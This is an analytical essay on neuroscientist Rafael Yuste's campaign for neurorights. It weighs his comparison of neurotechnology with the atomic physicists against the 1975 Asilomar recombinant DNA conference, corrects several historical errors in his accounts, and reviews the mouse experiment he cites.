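# Rafael Yuste's comparison of neurotechnology with nuclear physics and genetics

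## Who Yuste is and what he asks of scientists

Rafael Yuste is a Spanish-born neurobiologist at Columbia University. He builds tools that record and alter the activity of neurons, and since 2017 he has campaigned for laws to govern such tools. He argues that scientists who make them have a duty to press for rules before the tools spread. He usually supports this with the example of the physicists who built the atomic bomb, who he says were also the first to ask for controls on atomic energy. He turns far less often to genetics, which offers an alternative model. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, biologists set safety conditions for work with recombinant DNA (DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms).

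He defines neurotechnology, in Columbia Magazine's *The Need to Protect the Data in Our Brains*, as "methods or devices or tools to record or change brain activity." This includes electrodes that surgeons implant to treat Parkinson's disease, consumer headbands that pick up electrical signals through the scalp, and the lasers in his own laboratory. A brain–computer interface (BCI) is an implanted or worn device that links brain activity to a computer, so that a paralysed person can, for instance, steer a robotic arm by intending to move it. *Recommendations for Responsible Development and Application of Neurotechnologies* (Goering, Klein and colleagues, 2021), which Yuste co-wrote, calls recording brain activity "reading" and altering it "writing". Brain decoding is a form of reading in which an algorithm, now usually based on machine learning, infers words, images or intentions from the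 recorded activity. Yuste told Evans (2022), in an interview for the Los Angeles Review of Books series *Histories of Violence*, that reading had advanced much further than writing.

### Career

Yuste trained as a doctor in Madrid. In *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative*, Yuste (2017) recalls that summers in the Cambridge laboratory of the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner turned him towards basic research. In December 1988, as a doctoral student at Rockefeller University, he stained a whole field of living neurons with a dye that responds to calcium. Calcium rises inside a neuron when it fires, so a microscope shows which stained cells are active. He has worked with this method, calcium imaging, ever since, first at Bell Labs and from 1996 at Columbia, where he directs the NeuroTechnology Center.

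At a meeting in England in 2011, Yuste proposed building technology to record "every spike from every neuron" in a neural circuit. Several people in the room thought it impossible or far too expensive. George Church, a pioneer of the Human Genome Project, replied that critics had said the same about the genome. That evening Church, Yuste and three others circulated a draft plan to record from and manipulate every neuron in a circuit. The White House took up the idea, and in 2013 President Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative, a federal programme that by 2017 was funding more than 400 laboratories. An independent committee planned the work. Yuste found it "bittersweet" to be left behind and did not apply for the money. He nevertheless helped to start the programme that funds many of the tools he wants governments to regulate.

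### The mouse experiment

Yuste traces his campaign to a mouse experiment that his laboratory published in July 2019. In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) trained thirsty mice to lick a water spout when one pattern of drifting bars (the "Go" signal) appeared on a screen, and to hold back when the bars ran at right angles to it. They fixed each mouse's head under a microscope and imaged the upper layers of the primary visual cortex through a thinned patch of skull.

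The neurons there carried two added genes. One made the cell glow when it fired, and the other made it fire when light of a certain wavelength struck it, a technique called optogenetics. One laser could therefore record the neurons' activity and a second could trigger it. A hologram split the second beam so that it hit several chosen neurons at once but not their neighbours.

The team first read the neurons' activity and found a group of about 14, the "Go ensemble", that fired together reliably when the Go bars appeared. They then used a statistical model to identify "pattern completion neurons", the members most likely to set off the rest. Once they had identified these neurons, the experimenters could disturb the ensemble, strengthen it, or try to switch it on with nothing on the screen. They scored performance as the share of Go trials with a correct lick minus the share of other trials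 with a mistaken lick. The laser tests used six mice.

| On the screen | What the laser did | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear bars | Nothing | 82% |
| Clear bars | Fired 6 to 13 neurons outside the Go ensemble | 67% |
| Faint bars | Nothing | 58% |
| Faint bars | Fired pattern completion neurons, as few as two | 83% |
| Blank grey | Fired two such neurons, and the whole ensemble followed | 71% |
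| Blank grey | Fired two such neurons, and only part of the ensemble followed | 18% |

The blank-screen result is the one Yuste retells. He told The Japan Times (2021) that his team could make a mouse see bars that were not there, "as if it were a puppet." In Coda Story's *Who owns the rights to your brain*, he said the stimulated mice behaved identically to mice looking at the real image. The original figures are more modest. With no image on the screen, stimulating the two neurons activated the whole ensemble in only about 5% of attempts. When it did, the mice licked about as promptly as they did for real bars, which is a striking result for two neurons but some way from controlling an animal like a puppet. No one can ask a mouse what it saw, so the idea that the ensemble amounts to a perception is a hypothesis, and Carrillo-Reid and colleagues present it as one. There is much firmer evidence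 that stimulating a few well-chosen neurons helps a mouse act on an image it can barely make out.

### The "Oppenheimer moment"

Yuste calls what followed his "Oppenheimer moment". He gave a full account of it to Colado in November 2025, in *Nos hallamos al comienzo de una revolución darwiniana de la neurociencia*, an interview for the Spanish magazine Telos. He said he was happy that day because the result supported his theory of how the brain works and gave medicine a way to study hallucinations. That night he could not sleep. He thought that if his team could create false perceptions in animals, it was opening the way to manipulating people, and he compared himself with the physicist in the film *Oppenheimer* who grasps what his technology may do. He described it as a door that nobody could close again. In the Coda Story version, he talked it over with his wife, who works in human rights,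 and decided to help in "cleaning up the mess".

The dates do not fit the story neatly. In Falling Walls' *Rafael Yuste's Mission to Safeguard Neurorights in the Age of Neurotechnology* (2024), Yuste put the moment in 2014, five years before the paper appeared, yet in November 2017 he wrote that his laboratory was still testing what these ensembles do in behaviour. He told Evans instead that his concern began in early discussions about the BRAIN Initiative, when he started to worry that companies would bring medical tools into everyday commerce. These accounts may be compatible, since laboratories often see an effect years before they publish it and a person can have two worries at once. Still, his concern probably grew over several years rather than arising in a single night.

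### The argument

Yuste makes his case in lectures and interviews, and not in formal steps. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Neurotechnology is neutral, equally fit to heal people or to harm them, and what scientists can do to mice today someone will do to humans.
2. The scientists who build the tools see the danger before anyone else.
3. Rules that arrive after mass use arrive too late.
4. So the builders must press for rules now.

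Treating the technology as neutral allows Yuste to both promote it and warn against it. In his Zaragoza lecture, *Las nuevas neurotecnologías y su impacto en la ciencia, medicina y sociedad* (Yuste, 2019), he moves directly from neutrality to ethics. He told Evans that the step from mice to humans was "unavoidable", but this claim needs more support than he gives it. His mice had genetically altered neurons and a window in the skull, and he said in Zaragoza that the light could control cells only in about the top two millimetres of the cortex. *In new study DSI researchers controlled behavior in a mouse's brain*, from Columbia's Data Science Institute, reports that Luis Carrillo-Reid, who led the experiment, said the methods were still far from use in patients. Jared Genser, the human rights lawyer who campaigns with Yuste, told Coda Story that putting images into a human brain is "still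 far off".

Yuste's case is stronger for cruder forms of writing to the brain, which are already routine. More than 150,000 patients had electrodes in their brains by 2019, according to the Zaragoza lecture. *Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI* (Yuste and Goering, 2017) describes a man with a stimulator for depression who could no longer tell whether the way he treated people came from the device, his illness or himself, although no one had set out to change who he was.

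Yuste offers the least argument for his claim that the people who make a technology see its dangers first. He relies on the example of the physicists and on his own bad night. He seems to accept that seeing a danger first is different from knowing what to do about it. He and Goering concede that well-meaning technologists meet ethical dilemmas "for which they aren't prepared", and he told Evans that working with a human rights lawyer was a real breakthrough for him. On this reading, scientists warn of the danger and other people write most of the law.

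Yuste gives two examples of harmful delay. The first is social media, which companies spread to billions of people before anyone had weighed the harm. The second is nuclear weapons. In Columbia University's *Data for Good*, he says that more than a decade passed before the United Nations set up a commission to regulate them.

According to the student publication Bwog, Yuste said in a talk that brains need this more than newsfeeds do because a Facebook user knows the newsfeed comes from outside, whereas the mouse takes the outside signal for its own perception. The contrast is weaker than it sounds. Goering and colleagues, Yuste among them, point out that psychologists have planted false childhood memories using only words and pictures, and people take those memories for their own too. They think neurotechnology is new in its precision. Their practical point helps Yuste more than the puppet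 does, because a device is a discrete and visible intrusion that a state can regulate far more easily than it can regulate conversation.

### What he wants done

In May 2017 Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering brought about 25 neuroscientists, engineers, doctors and ethicists, including people from Google and the start-up Kernel, to Columbia's Morningside campus. The Morningside Group, as they called themselves, published its proposals in Nature that November. Yuste and Goering, writing for the group, named four areas of concern: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. Yuste later divided agency and identity in two, which gives the five "neurorights" of the present campaign. Columbia University describes them roughly like this:

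- Mental privacy: neural data (recordings of brain or nervous-system activity, and what others infer from them) stay private, and the law strictly controls their sale and use.
- Personal identity: no technology may disrupt a person's sense of self or blur the line between the person and the machine.
- Free will: people make their own decisions, without manipulation through neurotechnology.
- Fair access to mental augmentation: devices that enhance the mind must not widen the gap between rich and poor.
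- Protection from bias: designers guard against discrimination in the algorithms and give user groups a say in them.

Yuste told Colado that mental privacy is the most urgent of these because neurotechnology combined with AI can already decipher very personal parts of brain activity. It would protect people from having their brain activity read, although the experiment that kept him awake was about writing activity into the brain.

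He wants these rights in national law and in human rights treaties, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity in 2021. Under the proposals in *Nature*, people would have to opt in before anyone could share their neural data, and governments would restrict trade in such data much as US law bans the sale of organs. A new international convention would list prohibited uses, and a UN working group would check whether states complied. When Colado raised the objection that existing treaties already protect freedom of thought and that new law might do harm, Yuste called this a mistake born of ignorance. He pointed to a study of the treaties by the NeuroRights Foundation, the advocacy body he chairs. Columbia News' *New Report Promotes Innovation and Protects Human Rights in Neurotechnology* (2022) gives the study's title as *International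 Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology*. Yuste co-wrote the study, so it is not independent support for his position.

Yuste wants an oath as well as the law. He told his audience in Zaragoza that doctors have sworn since Hippocrates to use their knowledge for the patient's good, and that people who develop neurotechnology or AI should adopt a similar code during their training. His colleagues at Columbia have drafted one, the "technocratic oath", for engineers, scientists and entrepreneurs.

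An oath is a form of self-regulation, in which a profession sets and enforces its own rules. Yuste has come to trust self-regulation less. In early November 2017 he still imagined professional scientific committees carrying out guidelines, with government and civil society taking part. A week later, the Nature paper called for a convention. By 2022 he was telling Evans that such matters could not be left to soft law, meaning guidelines and codes without legal force.

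Yuste wants research to continue. "We shouldn't stop trying to develop tools", he said in the same interview, and he spoke of the patients and relatives who write to him almost every day asking for help. The Nature paper warns that outright bans could push technologies underground. It recommends strict regulation of military uses, and says that any moratorium, an agreed pause, should be global and led by the UN. The US military helped pay for the mouse experiment in Yuste's own laboratory, through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the US Army Research Office.

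### The precedents, and the book

Yuste and Goering cite many precedents, including the 1925 Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons, the UN Atomic Energy Commission, the limits then emerging on gene editing in humans, the 2010 convention against enforced disappearance, and the Hippocratic oath. They judge three other texts insufficient for neurotechnology: the 1964 Declaration of Helsinki and the 1979 Belmont Report, both on research with human subjects, and the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles. They do not cite the 1975 Asilomar conference.

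Yuste has since returned to the atomic precedent more often than to any other. It comes up in his interviews with Evans, Columbia Magazine, Coda Story and Colado. His office overlooks Pupin Hall, where Columbia physicists worked on the Manhattan Project, which helps explain why. In 2017 he and Goering cited the UN commission as a model for governments, but in the later interviews he cites the physicists as a model for scientists like himself.

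Paidós published his book *Neuroderechos* ("Neurorights") in Spanish in November 2025 and features that comparison prominently in its promotion. The publisher's synopsis, Planeta's *Neuroderechos* (2025), describes a memoir that runs from homemade microscopes in Madrid to meetings with Barack Obama, the UN secretary-general António Guterres and the Spanish prime minister Pedro Sánchez. It also says that every scientific advance demands a legal framework, as Oppenheimer warned about atomic energy. That claim is much broader than Yuste needs, since his case rests on what is special about the brain. His core reasoning has barely changed. A passage from the book quoted by datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data site, says that technology able to measure and change brain activity will "sooner or later" decipher and alter the mind. The book also promises a new humanism founded on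 brain science, as the Zaragoza lecture already did. Its main addition is the record of the lobbying.

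## The comparison with the atomic physicists

Yuste sometimes uses the atomic physicists as a model and sometimes as a warning. He told Columbia Magazine that they were "the first ones to argue for regulating" atomic energy, and shortly before that he had told Evans that their advocacy led the UN to set up an Atomic Energy Commission in Vienna. In the Columbia University profile of about 2020, he concludes from the UN's delay of more than a decade that this time "we can't afford to wait".

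In his interviews, Yuste usually says that the physicists acted, as the biologists did, and he presents them as a model at least as prominently as a warning. He used the model again in Smith's *Telegraph* article *How AI is learning to read the human mind* (2023) and in an interview with Spain's national centre for cardiovascular research, CNIC's *Rafael Yuste* (2023), where he called nuclear power "the clearest example" of science advancing faster than the law. He gave his fullest version in testimony to a Spanish Senate committee in December 2024, recorded in the Senado's *Diario de Sesiones* (2024). He told the senators that the best solution for neurotechnology would be a treaty and an international agency like the one for nuclear energy.

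He also cites the international rules on atomic energy and on chemical and biological weapons as possible models for regulating neurotechnology, in a podcast summarised in the Tällberg Foundation's *Understanding—and Protecting—Neurorights* (2021).

The physicists' example can be both a model and a cautionary tale if they spoke promptly and governments were slow to act. But then a prompt warning from the people who built the technology was not enough, and Yuste's argument depends on such warnings having considerable influence. The historical record shows how much influence they had in the 1940s.

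### Yuste's version of events

Yuste gets several details wrong. He told Evans that physicists built the first atomic reactor in Pupin Hall, the building below his office window. The physics department's account, Columbia University's *Manhattan Project*, mentions no reactor there. In January 1939, soon after news of nuclear fission reached New York, a team that included Enrico Fermi and John Dunning used the cyclotron in Pupin's basement for the first fission experiment in the United States. A year later, Columbia physicists identified the rare isotope uranium-235 as the part of uranium a weapon would need. Dunning and Harold Urey then led the development of a way to separate it.

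The first reactor was Chicago Pile-1, which produced the first controlled, self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942 (University of Chicago Magazine, 2017). The strongest support for Yuste's version is that Fermi and the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard tested stacks of uranium and graphite at Columbia in 1941, but none of those stacks could keep a reaction going.

In the film scene that Yuste described to Colado, J. Robert Oppenheimer switches on a reactor. Oppenheimer did not start one. Fermi ran the Chicago reactor, and Oppenheimer watched a bomb test in July 1945. Yuste also told the senators that Oppenheimer's group began the Manhattan Project next door to Yuste's laboratory, but Oppenheimer was in California when the Columbia work began. From 1943 he directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs. The project took its name from Manhattan, as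 Yuste said, but the name came from an Army engineers' office on Broadway.

These small slips matter less than his confusion of two international bodies. The UN General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution, in January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima. The commission met in New York, reached no agreement that the great powers would accept, and ended in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in Vienna, dates from 1957. Yuste and Goering named the commission correctly in 2017 but left out that it failed. In his interviews with Evans and CNIC, Yuste gives the commission's name to the Vienna agency, and so presents the commission's quick failure and the agency's slow, partial success as a single success.

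The mix-up also undermines the warning. "More than a decade" is about right for the IAEA, but the UN had a commission on atomic weapons within months. The problem in 1946 was that the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree.

### What the physicists did

Szilard first tried to keep fission research secret. In February 1939 he realised that fission might release enough neutrons to set off a chain reaction and asked colleagues at Columbia and in Paris to keep such results out of the journals. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published that spring anyway, and the Columbia physicists then published too. Szilard had more success in 1940, when American physicists agreed to withhold sensitive papers. Fermi kept back a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so would suit a reactor. German physicists relied on a less accurate measurement and turned to heavy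 water, which was very scarce.

This was self-regulation, and it partly worked. But its purpose was to keep the bomb from Hitler, and Szilard was meanwhile trying to interest the American government in atomic energy. An essay that Portside republished recounts how he helped persuade Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. *Science without a conscience. Technology at war's service* describes the letter, dated August 1939, in which Einstein warned that Germany might obtain uranium from the Belgian Congo. It was the physicists' first famous warning to a government, and it helped to start the bomb project.

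Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who advised the scientists at Los Alamos, argued early for international control. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb was ready. They refused, and that September they agreed to have him watched in case he leaked secrets. Bohr is probably the best example Yuste could choose, because he raised the issue a year before anyone had a bomb, but in these interviews Yuste refers only to Oppenheimer and to "the physicists" in general.

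In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, sent the War Department what became known as the Franck Report. They predicted an arms race if the United States used the bomb without warning, and proposed demonstrating it first in a desert or on a barren island. They also wanted international control, perhaps beginning with rationing uranium ore. They wrote as a few citizens who knew of a danger kept secret from everyone else, and claimed no special authority on policy.

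Oppenheimer took the other side. The same month, he, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the government as a panel that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb on Japan. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems it raised.

In July Szilard collected about 70 signatures in Chicago for a petition to President Truman. The signers asked him not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender in detail and had refused them. The petition almost certainly did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. One signer was Wilfrid Rall, a young physicist who, according to the Nuclear Museum, later became a pioneer of computational neuroscience.

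After Hiroshima, the scientists could speak openly, and they turned to Congress. The War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role in running atomic energy and imposed heavy penalties on scientists who breached secrecy. Researchers from Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed a federation and lobbied against it in Washington. Oppenheimer again disagreed with them at first and supported the bill. In August 1946, Truman instead signed the Atomic Energy Act, which put a civilian commission in charge. The commission continued to make bombs, and the Act maintained strict secrecy, with the death penalty for the worst breaches.

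Oppenheimer's own contribution to international control also dates from 1946, and it is the best reason to include him in the story. He did much of the thinking behind the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a plan for an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. The report expressed doubt that inspectors could police national programmes, because the same plants could serve peace or war. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the UN commission, added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's version while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

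The Vienna agency came out of "Atoms for Peace", a speech that President Eisenhower gave to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Yuste told the senators that Oppenheimer and his group gave the speech together with Eisenhower, who he said was president of the university at the time. Eisenhower gave it alone, and he had by then left Columbia and become president of the United States. Oppenheimer contributed indirectly, through a government panel he chaired that had urged more candour with the public about the arms race. The speech grew out of drafts on that theme. Five days before he delivered it, Eisenhower ordered officials to cut off Oppenheimer's access to nuclear secrets.

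### How much the scientists caused

The physicists had their greatest effect on the Atomic Energy Act. The War Department's bill might have ended the prospect of civilian control without their opposition, although they also had the help of allies in the Senate and a public that had just learned of Hiroshima. They failed to influence the use of the bomb. They shaped the ideas in the 1946 plan, but it failed for reasons beyond any scientist's control.

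The physicists contributed indirectly to the creation of the Vienna agency. They had put international control on the agenda, but diplomats negotiated the agency's statute, and Eisenhower had his own motives, including promoting civil nuclear power and gaining an advantage over the Soviet Union in world opinion. Yuste says that the physicists gave their warning and "that's why" the body in Vienna exists, but he omits the eleven years in which their own scheme collapsed and a weaker one replaced it.

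He also overrates the agency. He told the senators, with his fingers crossed, that it had controlled both peaceful and military uses of atomic energy "sin ningún fallo" (without any failure). It has never controlled the arsenals of the nuclear powers. Its inspectors gained wide access only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without the bomb opened their civil plants. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared, and North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Yuste's admiration is still partly justified. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and only nine have it today. Inspection is part of the reason, along with alliances and the cost of building a bomb.

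### Does neurotechnology resemble the bomb?

The case for an agency like the IAEA depends on the conditions that made even this limited nuclear control possible. One was that governments owned nearly everything. The Act of 1946 made the US government the sole owner of the country's fissile material, so anyone who wanted to restrain the technology knew whom to talk to. Neurotechnology, by contrast, is growing in what GESDA's *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind* calls a "highly distributed ecosystem". Yuste's foundation studied 30 companies that make consumer devices, and he told the senators that all 30 take ownership of the user's neural data and 29 give themselves the right to sell it. A year later he told Colado that most of them do sell the data, a stronger claim that needs different evidence.

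Nuclear inspectors can also measure the material they monitor. The IAEA estimates that a first bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, and its accountants check whether that much is missing. Neural data have no weight, and a company can copy them for almost nothing. Yuste told the senators with some pride that Chile's Supreme Court had made an American headset maker delete everything it held on a Chilean customer who sued. The ruling gave that customer a real remedy, but no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone.

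Hiroshima also helped the physicists get a hearing. They had argued for international control before August 1945 and almost nobody with power had listened, but afterwards senators wanted to hear from them. A leak of brain recordings or a slow change in a patient's personality would not bring campaigners that kind of attention. The comparison may be unfair to Yuste here, because he has managed without a catastrophe. By the end of 2024, Chile, the Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul, Colorado and California had all passed protections for brain activity or neural data, with almost no votes against. The contrast with 1946 suggests that mental privacy is much easier to agree on than disarmament, at least while it requires little of governments.

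The comparison works best for military uses. In the Senate, Yuste described neurological weapons as a possible new field of war and said that national security was one reason the great powers were paying for this research. He had spoken to Evans of a possible arms race and of a large Chinese brain programme that he believed the military ran. Rivalry of that kind defeated the Baruch Plan. Yet he told Evans in the same interview that he was more worried, for the time being, about big corporations, and the history of the bomb offers little guidance about them.

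The treaties on chemical and biological weapons are closer precedents in some ways, but they are only partly encouraging. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both kinds of weapon but let states stockpile them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned possession but created no inspectors, and after joining it the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 sends inspectors to private factories as well as military sites. It is the most useful of these precedents for Yuste because it shows that states can agree to inspect an ordinary industry, although its inspectors look for particular chemicals in particular plants.

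Yuste seems to partly recognise the problem. He admitted to the senators that a global agency would be extremely hard to achieve. When one of them asked whether to regulate the technologies or write new rights, he preferred rights, because technologies keep falling outside the rules written for them. The IAEA, by contrast, monitors nuclear materials and plants. He also described a Chilean bill that would treat all neurotechnology as medical and require the health authority to approve each device. That approach suits neurotechnology much better than the IAEA's, since a regulator can block the sale of a headset without tracking every recording the headset makes.

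So far, the UN system has produced little that resembles the IAEA. In November 2025, member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that states can use as a basis for their own policies. Yuste had already judged this kind of soft law inadequate.

### Who must speak first

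A defender of Yuste can concede most of this, because on the most charitable reading the comparison is about who has to speak first, not what kind of institution follows. He told the senators that scientists who develop a technology must explain it and its consequences to society and then take a personal part in regulating it. He left the decisions to the senators, telling them "ustedes tienen el mandato" ("you have the mandate"). Bohr, Franck and Szilard did roughly what he asks, and the failure of Baruch and the Soviet delegate to agree does not count against them. The essay in Portside takes a similar view, treating the atomic scientists of Chicago and elsewhere as a model of responsible science that still applies.

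This is a good reply, and it preserves much of the argument. It also makes the comparison more modest than Yuste's usual one, because he cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as proof that speaking up works.

The comparison is also weakened by the fact that the physicists knew first because their work was secret. Hardly anyone outside the project could have written the Franck Report. Neuroscientists publish their results, so outsiders were also in a position to give the warning. The people who build neurotechnology may still understand sooner than others what a laboratory method could become, and a senator is more likely to invite the scientist who made a mouse see bars. But Marcello Ienca, an ethicist, and Roberto Andorno, a lawyer, proposed the remedy, new human rights to mental privacy and mental integrity, in April 2017, a month before the Morningside Group met.

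The scientists who built the bomb also disagreed with one another. Those in Chicago had largely finished their part of the work by the spring of 1945 and had time to think about its consequences, while those at Los Alamos were still racing to finish. Scientific American's *The Manhattan Project Shows Scientists’ Moral and Ethical Responsibilities* objects to putting Oppenheimer at the centre of the story and prefers Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project. Rotblat would fit Yuste's comparison poorly, because Yuste wants the research to continue. Oppenheimer, who helped build the bomb and worried about it afterwards, fits better, but in June 1945 Oppenheimer advised using it on Japan while Franck and Szilard were asking for restraint.

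## The comparison with genetics and the 1975 Asilomar conference

In July 1974 eleven American scientists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA until someone had assessed the risks. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The following February biologists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, and agreed on conditions for resuming the experiments. Yuste rarely mentions these biologists, though they look like a better model for him than Oppenheimer does, because the atomic physicists never managed a similar pause.

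### Yuste's remarks on genetics

Yuste does talk about genetics, but mostly as science and seldom as a lesson in regulation. In his Zaragoza lecture Yuste compared the firing of neurons to the genetic code, and said that brain mapping would climb from simple animals to humans as the Human Genome Project had. He told CNIC in 2023 that mapping a brain is like sequencing a genome, since having the sequence is different from understanding it. A year later he told the Senado that an economic argument had won over the US Congress: every dollar spent on the genome had returned 124 dollars. (Obama's figure, in his 2013 State of the Union address, was 140.)

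On all three occasions, Yuste used medicine or nuclear energy as his example when he discussed regulation. He did not mention the 1975 Asilomar conference on any of them, or in his interview with Colado. Other people compare his field to Asilomar more often than he does.

In a debate in Madrid on 25 February 2023, printed in the magazine Minerva, the historian of science José Manuel Sánchez Ron reminded Yuste how much Asilomar had influenced biologists. He added that the biologists' concern had faded over the years, and that he did not know how many scientists shared Yuste's concern about neurorights. Yuste replied, "No existe" ("It doesn't exist"). He explained that people associate human rights with torture and disappearances, but he did not respond to the point about Asilomar.

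If he meant concern about ethics in general, he was wrong. BrainMind's *Neuroethics Advisory Meeting Report 2020* (2020), from a network that connects brain scientists with investors, recounts that neuroscientists, philosophers and lawyers formed the International Neuroethics Society at Asilomar. More likely, he meant that few scientists think of brain technology as a human rights matter, which is plausible. But his argument depends on the people who build a technology seeing its dangers first, and here he says that most of them have not seen this one. On the other hand, their lack of concern gives him a good reason to prefer law, since scientists who are not worried about a technology are unlikely to restrain themselves.

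The "Asilomar" in his 2017 *Nature* paper refers to a later meeting at the same conference centre. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, brought together researchers and executives, who drew up 23 principles on matters such as safety, privacy and shared benefit. Yuste and Goering do not explain what these Asilomar AI Principles lack. The principles would give people control over the data they generate, but their apparent shortcomings are that nobody has to follow them and that they do not mention the brain.

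Yuste and Goering reject the Belmont Report in the same sentence. But they had cited it in an earlier essay that made similar arguments, according to Martineau's Columbia press release, *Experts Call for Ethics Rules to Protect Privacy, Free Will*.

### How the pause and the rules worked

The worry began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA and copy them in bacteria, so many laboratories would soon be able to do such experiments.

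Berg and ten others published their letter the next summer. They asked scientists to hold off on giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and on joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, to write guidelines. López Baroni (2022), in *Las moratorias científicas en el contexto de la Declaración Universal*, argues that these biologists invented a kind of norm that lawyers have undervalued, the voluntary, temporary and universal scientific moratorium. He adds that scientists have since declared other moratoriums, with uneven results.

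About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, came to Asilomar in February 1975, including a Soviet delegation. A few lawyers also came, as did 16 journalists who agreed not to file stories until the end. Yuste later spent his summers in the Cambridge laboratory of Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers. His personal link to the biologists is therefore closer than his link to the physicists of Pupin Hall, which he can see from his office.

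The participants argued for days over whether anyone could estimate the risks. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without new rules. On the evening before the final session, the lawyers explained that a laboratory might have to pay for any injuries it caused, which helped the participants focus.

The participants agreed to match containment to the estimated risk. They described four levels, from minimal to high, which combined physical barriers, such as safety cabinets and sealed rooms, with biological ones. The biological barriers, which Brenner promoted, were bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. A scientist moving genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature could work at an ordinary bench, while riskier experiments needed more of both barriers. The participants deferred a few experiments, such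 as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

In June 1976 NIH turned this scheme into detailed guidelines. They set levels of physical containment from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, with airlocks and showers, and three grades of weakened host. DNA from monkeys and other primates needed close to the strictest combination, because it was the most likely to carry viruses that infect people. The guidelines were not law, but a scientist who broke them could lose public funding, which almost everyone in the field depended on. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave recombinant DNA to two patients abroad without approval, and NIH took away some of his grants.

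NIH loosened the rules in stages from the end of the 1970s. By then researchers had tested the fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice, which almost never became infected. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions.

The best feature of the 1975 model is probably that its strict rules relax as evidence comes in, and it is hard to see how Yuste could copy this. Legislators do not write constitutional rights intending to loosen them, and an experiment on mice could not show that a company's use of neural data is harmless.

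### What the organisers left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda because they wanted an agreement on laboratory safety in under four days, and either subject could have prevented one. The omission of weapons looks worse now than it did then, because Soviet biologists took part in the discussions of containment and their country's secret weapons programme later used the new methods.

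The genetic modification of humans became an issue again four decades after Asilomar with CRISPR, a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Gene editing is the one precedent from genetics that Yuste and Goering clearly endorse. They want national and international guidelines to limit technologies that augment the mind, "as is happening for gene editing in humans".

That was a reasonable example in November 2017. Two years earlier, the organising committee of an international summit had declared it irresponsible to make babies from edited embryos until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. But a year after the *Nature* paper, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A court jailed him for practising medicine illegally, and China later made such work a specific crime.

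The case makes gene editing a weaker example of restraint by consensus. It also supports Yuste's view that guidelines are not enough, although in China, too, the specific law came after the births. An article in the Spanish magazine Telos discusses who should set the limits on editing embryos, and treats recombinant DNA as the closest precedent. The organisers of the 1975 conference had deliberately avoided that question.

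### Who got to define the problem

Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility*, a *Science* article for the conference's fiftieth anniversary, that Asilomar's legacy lies more in its approach to scientific self-regulation than in any particular rule. He calls it a "near-mythic" precedent, in which scientists govern themselves, the public trusts them and society benefits. He and other critics object that the scientists also defined the problem themselves, as one of laboratory safety, on which they were the experts, and left little room for others to ask who would own the technology or whether people should use it at all. Senator Edward Kennedy made much the same complaint in 1975, accusing the scientists of making public policy in private.

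The best evidence for the critics comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of local residents to examine it. The residents listened to scientists on both sides for months, then let the research go ahead with a few extra precautions, which showed that ordinary citizens could handle the subject. Meanwhile, many biologists lobbied Congress against bills to regulate their work, and none of the bills passed.

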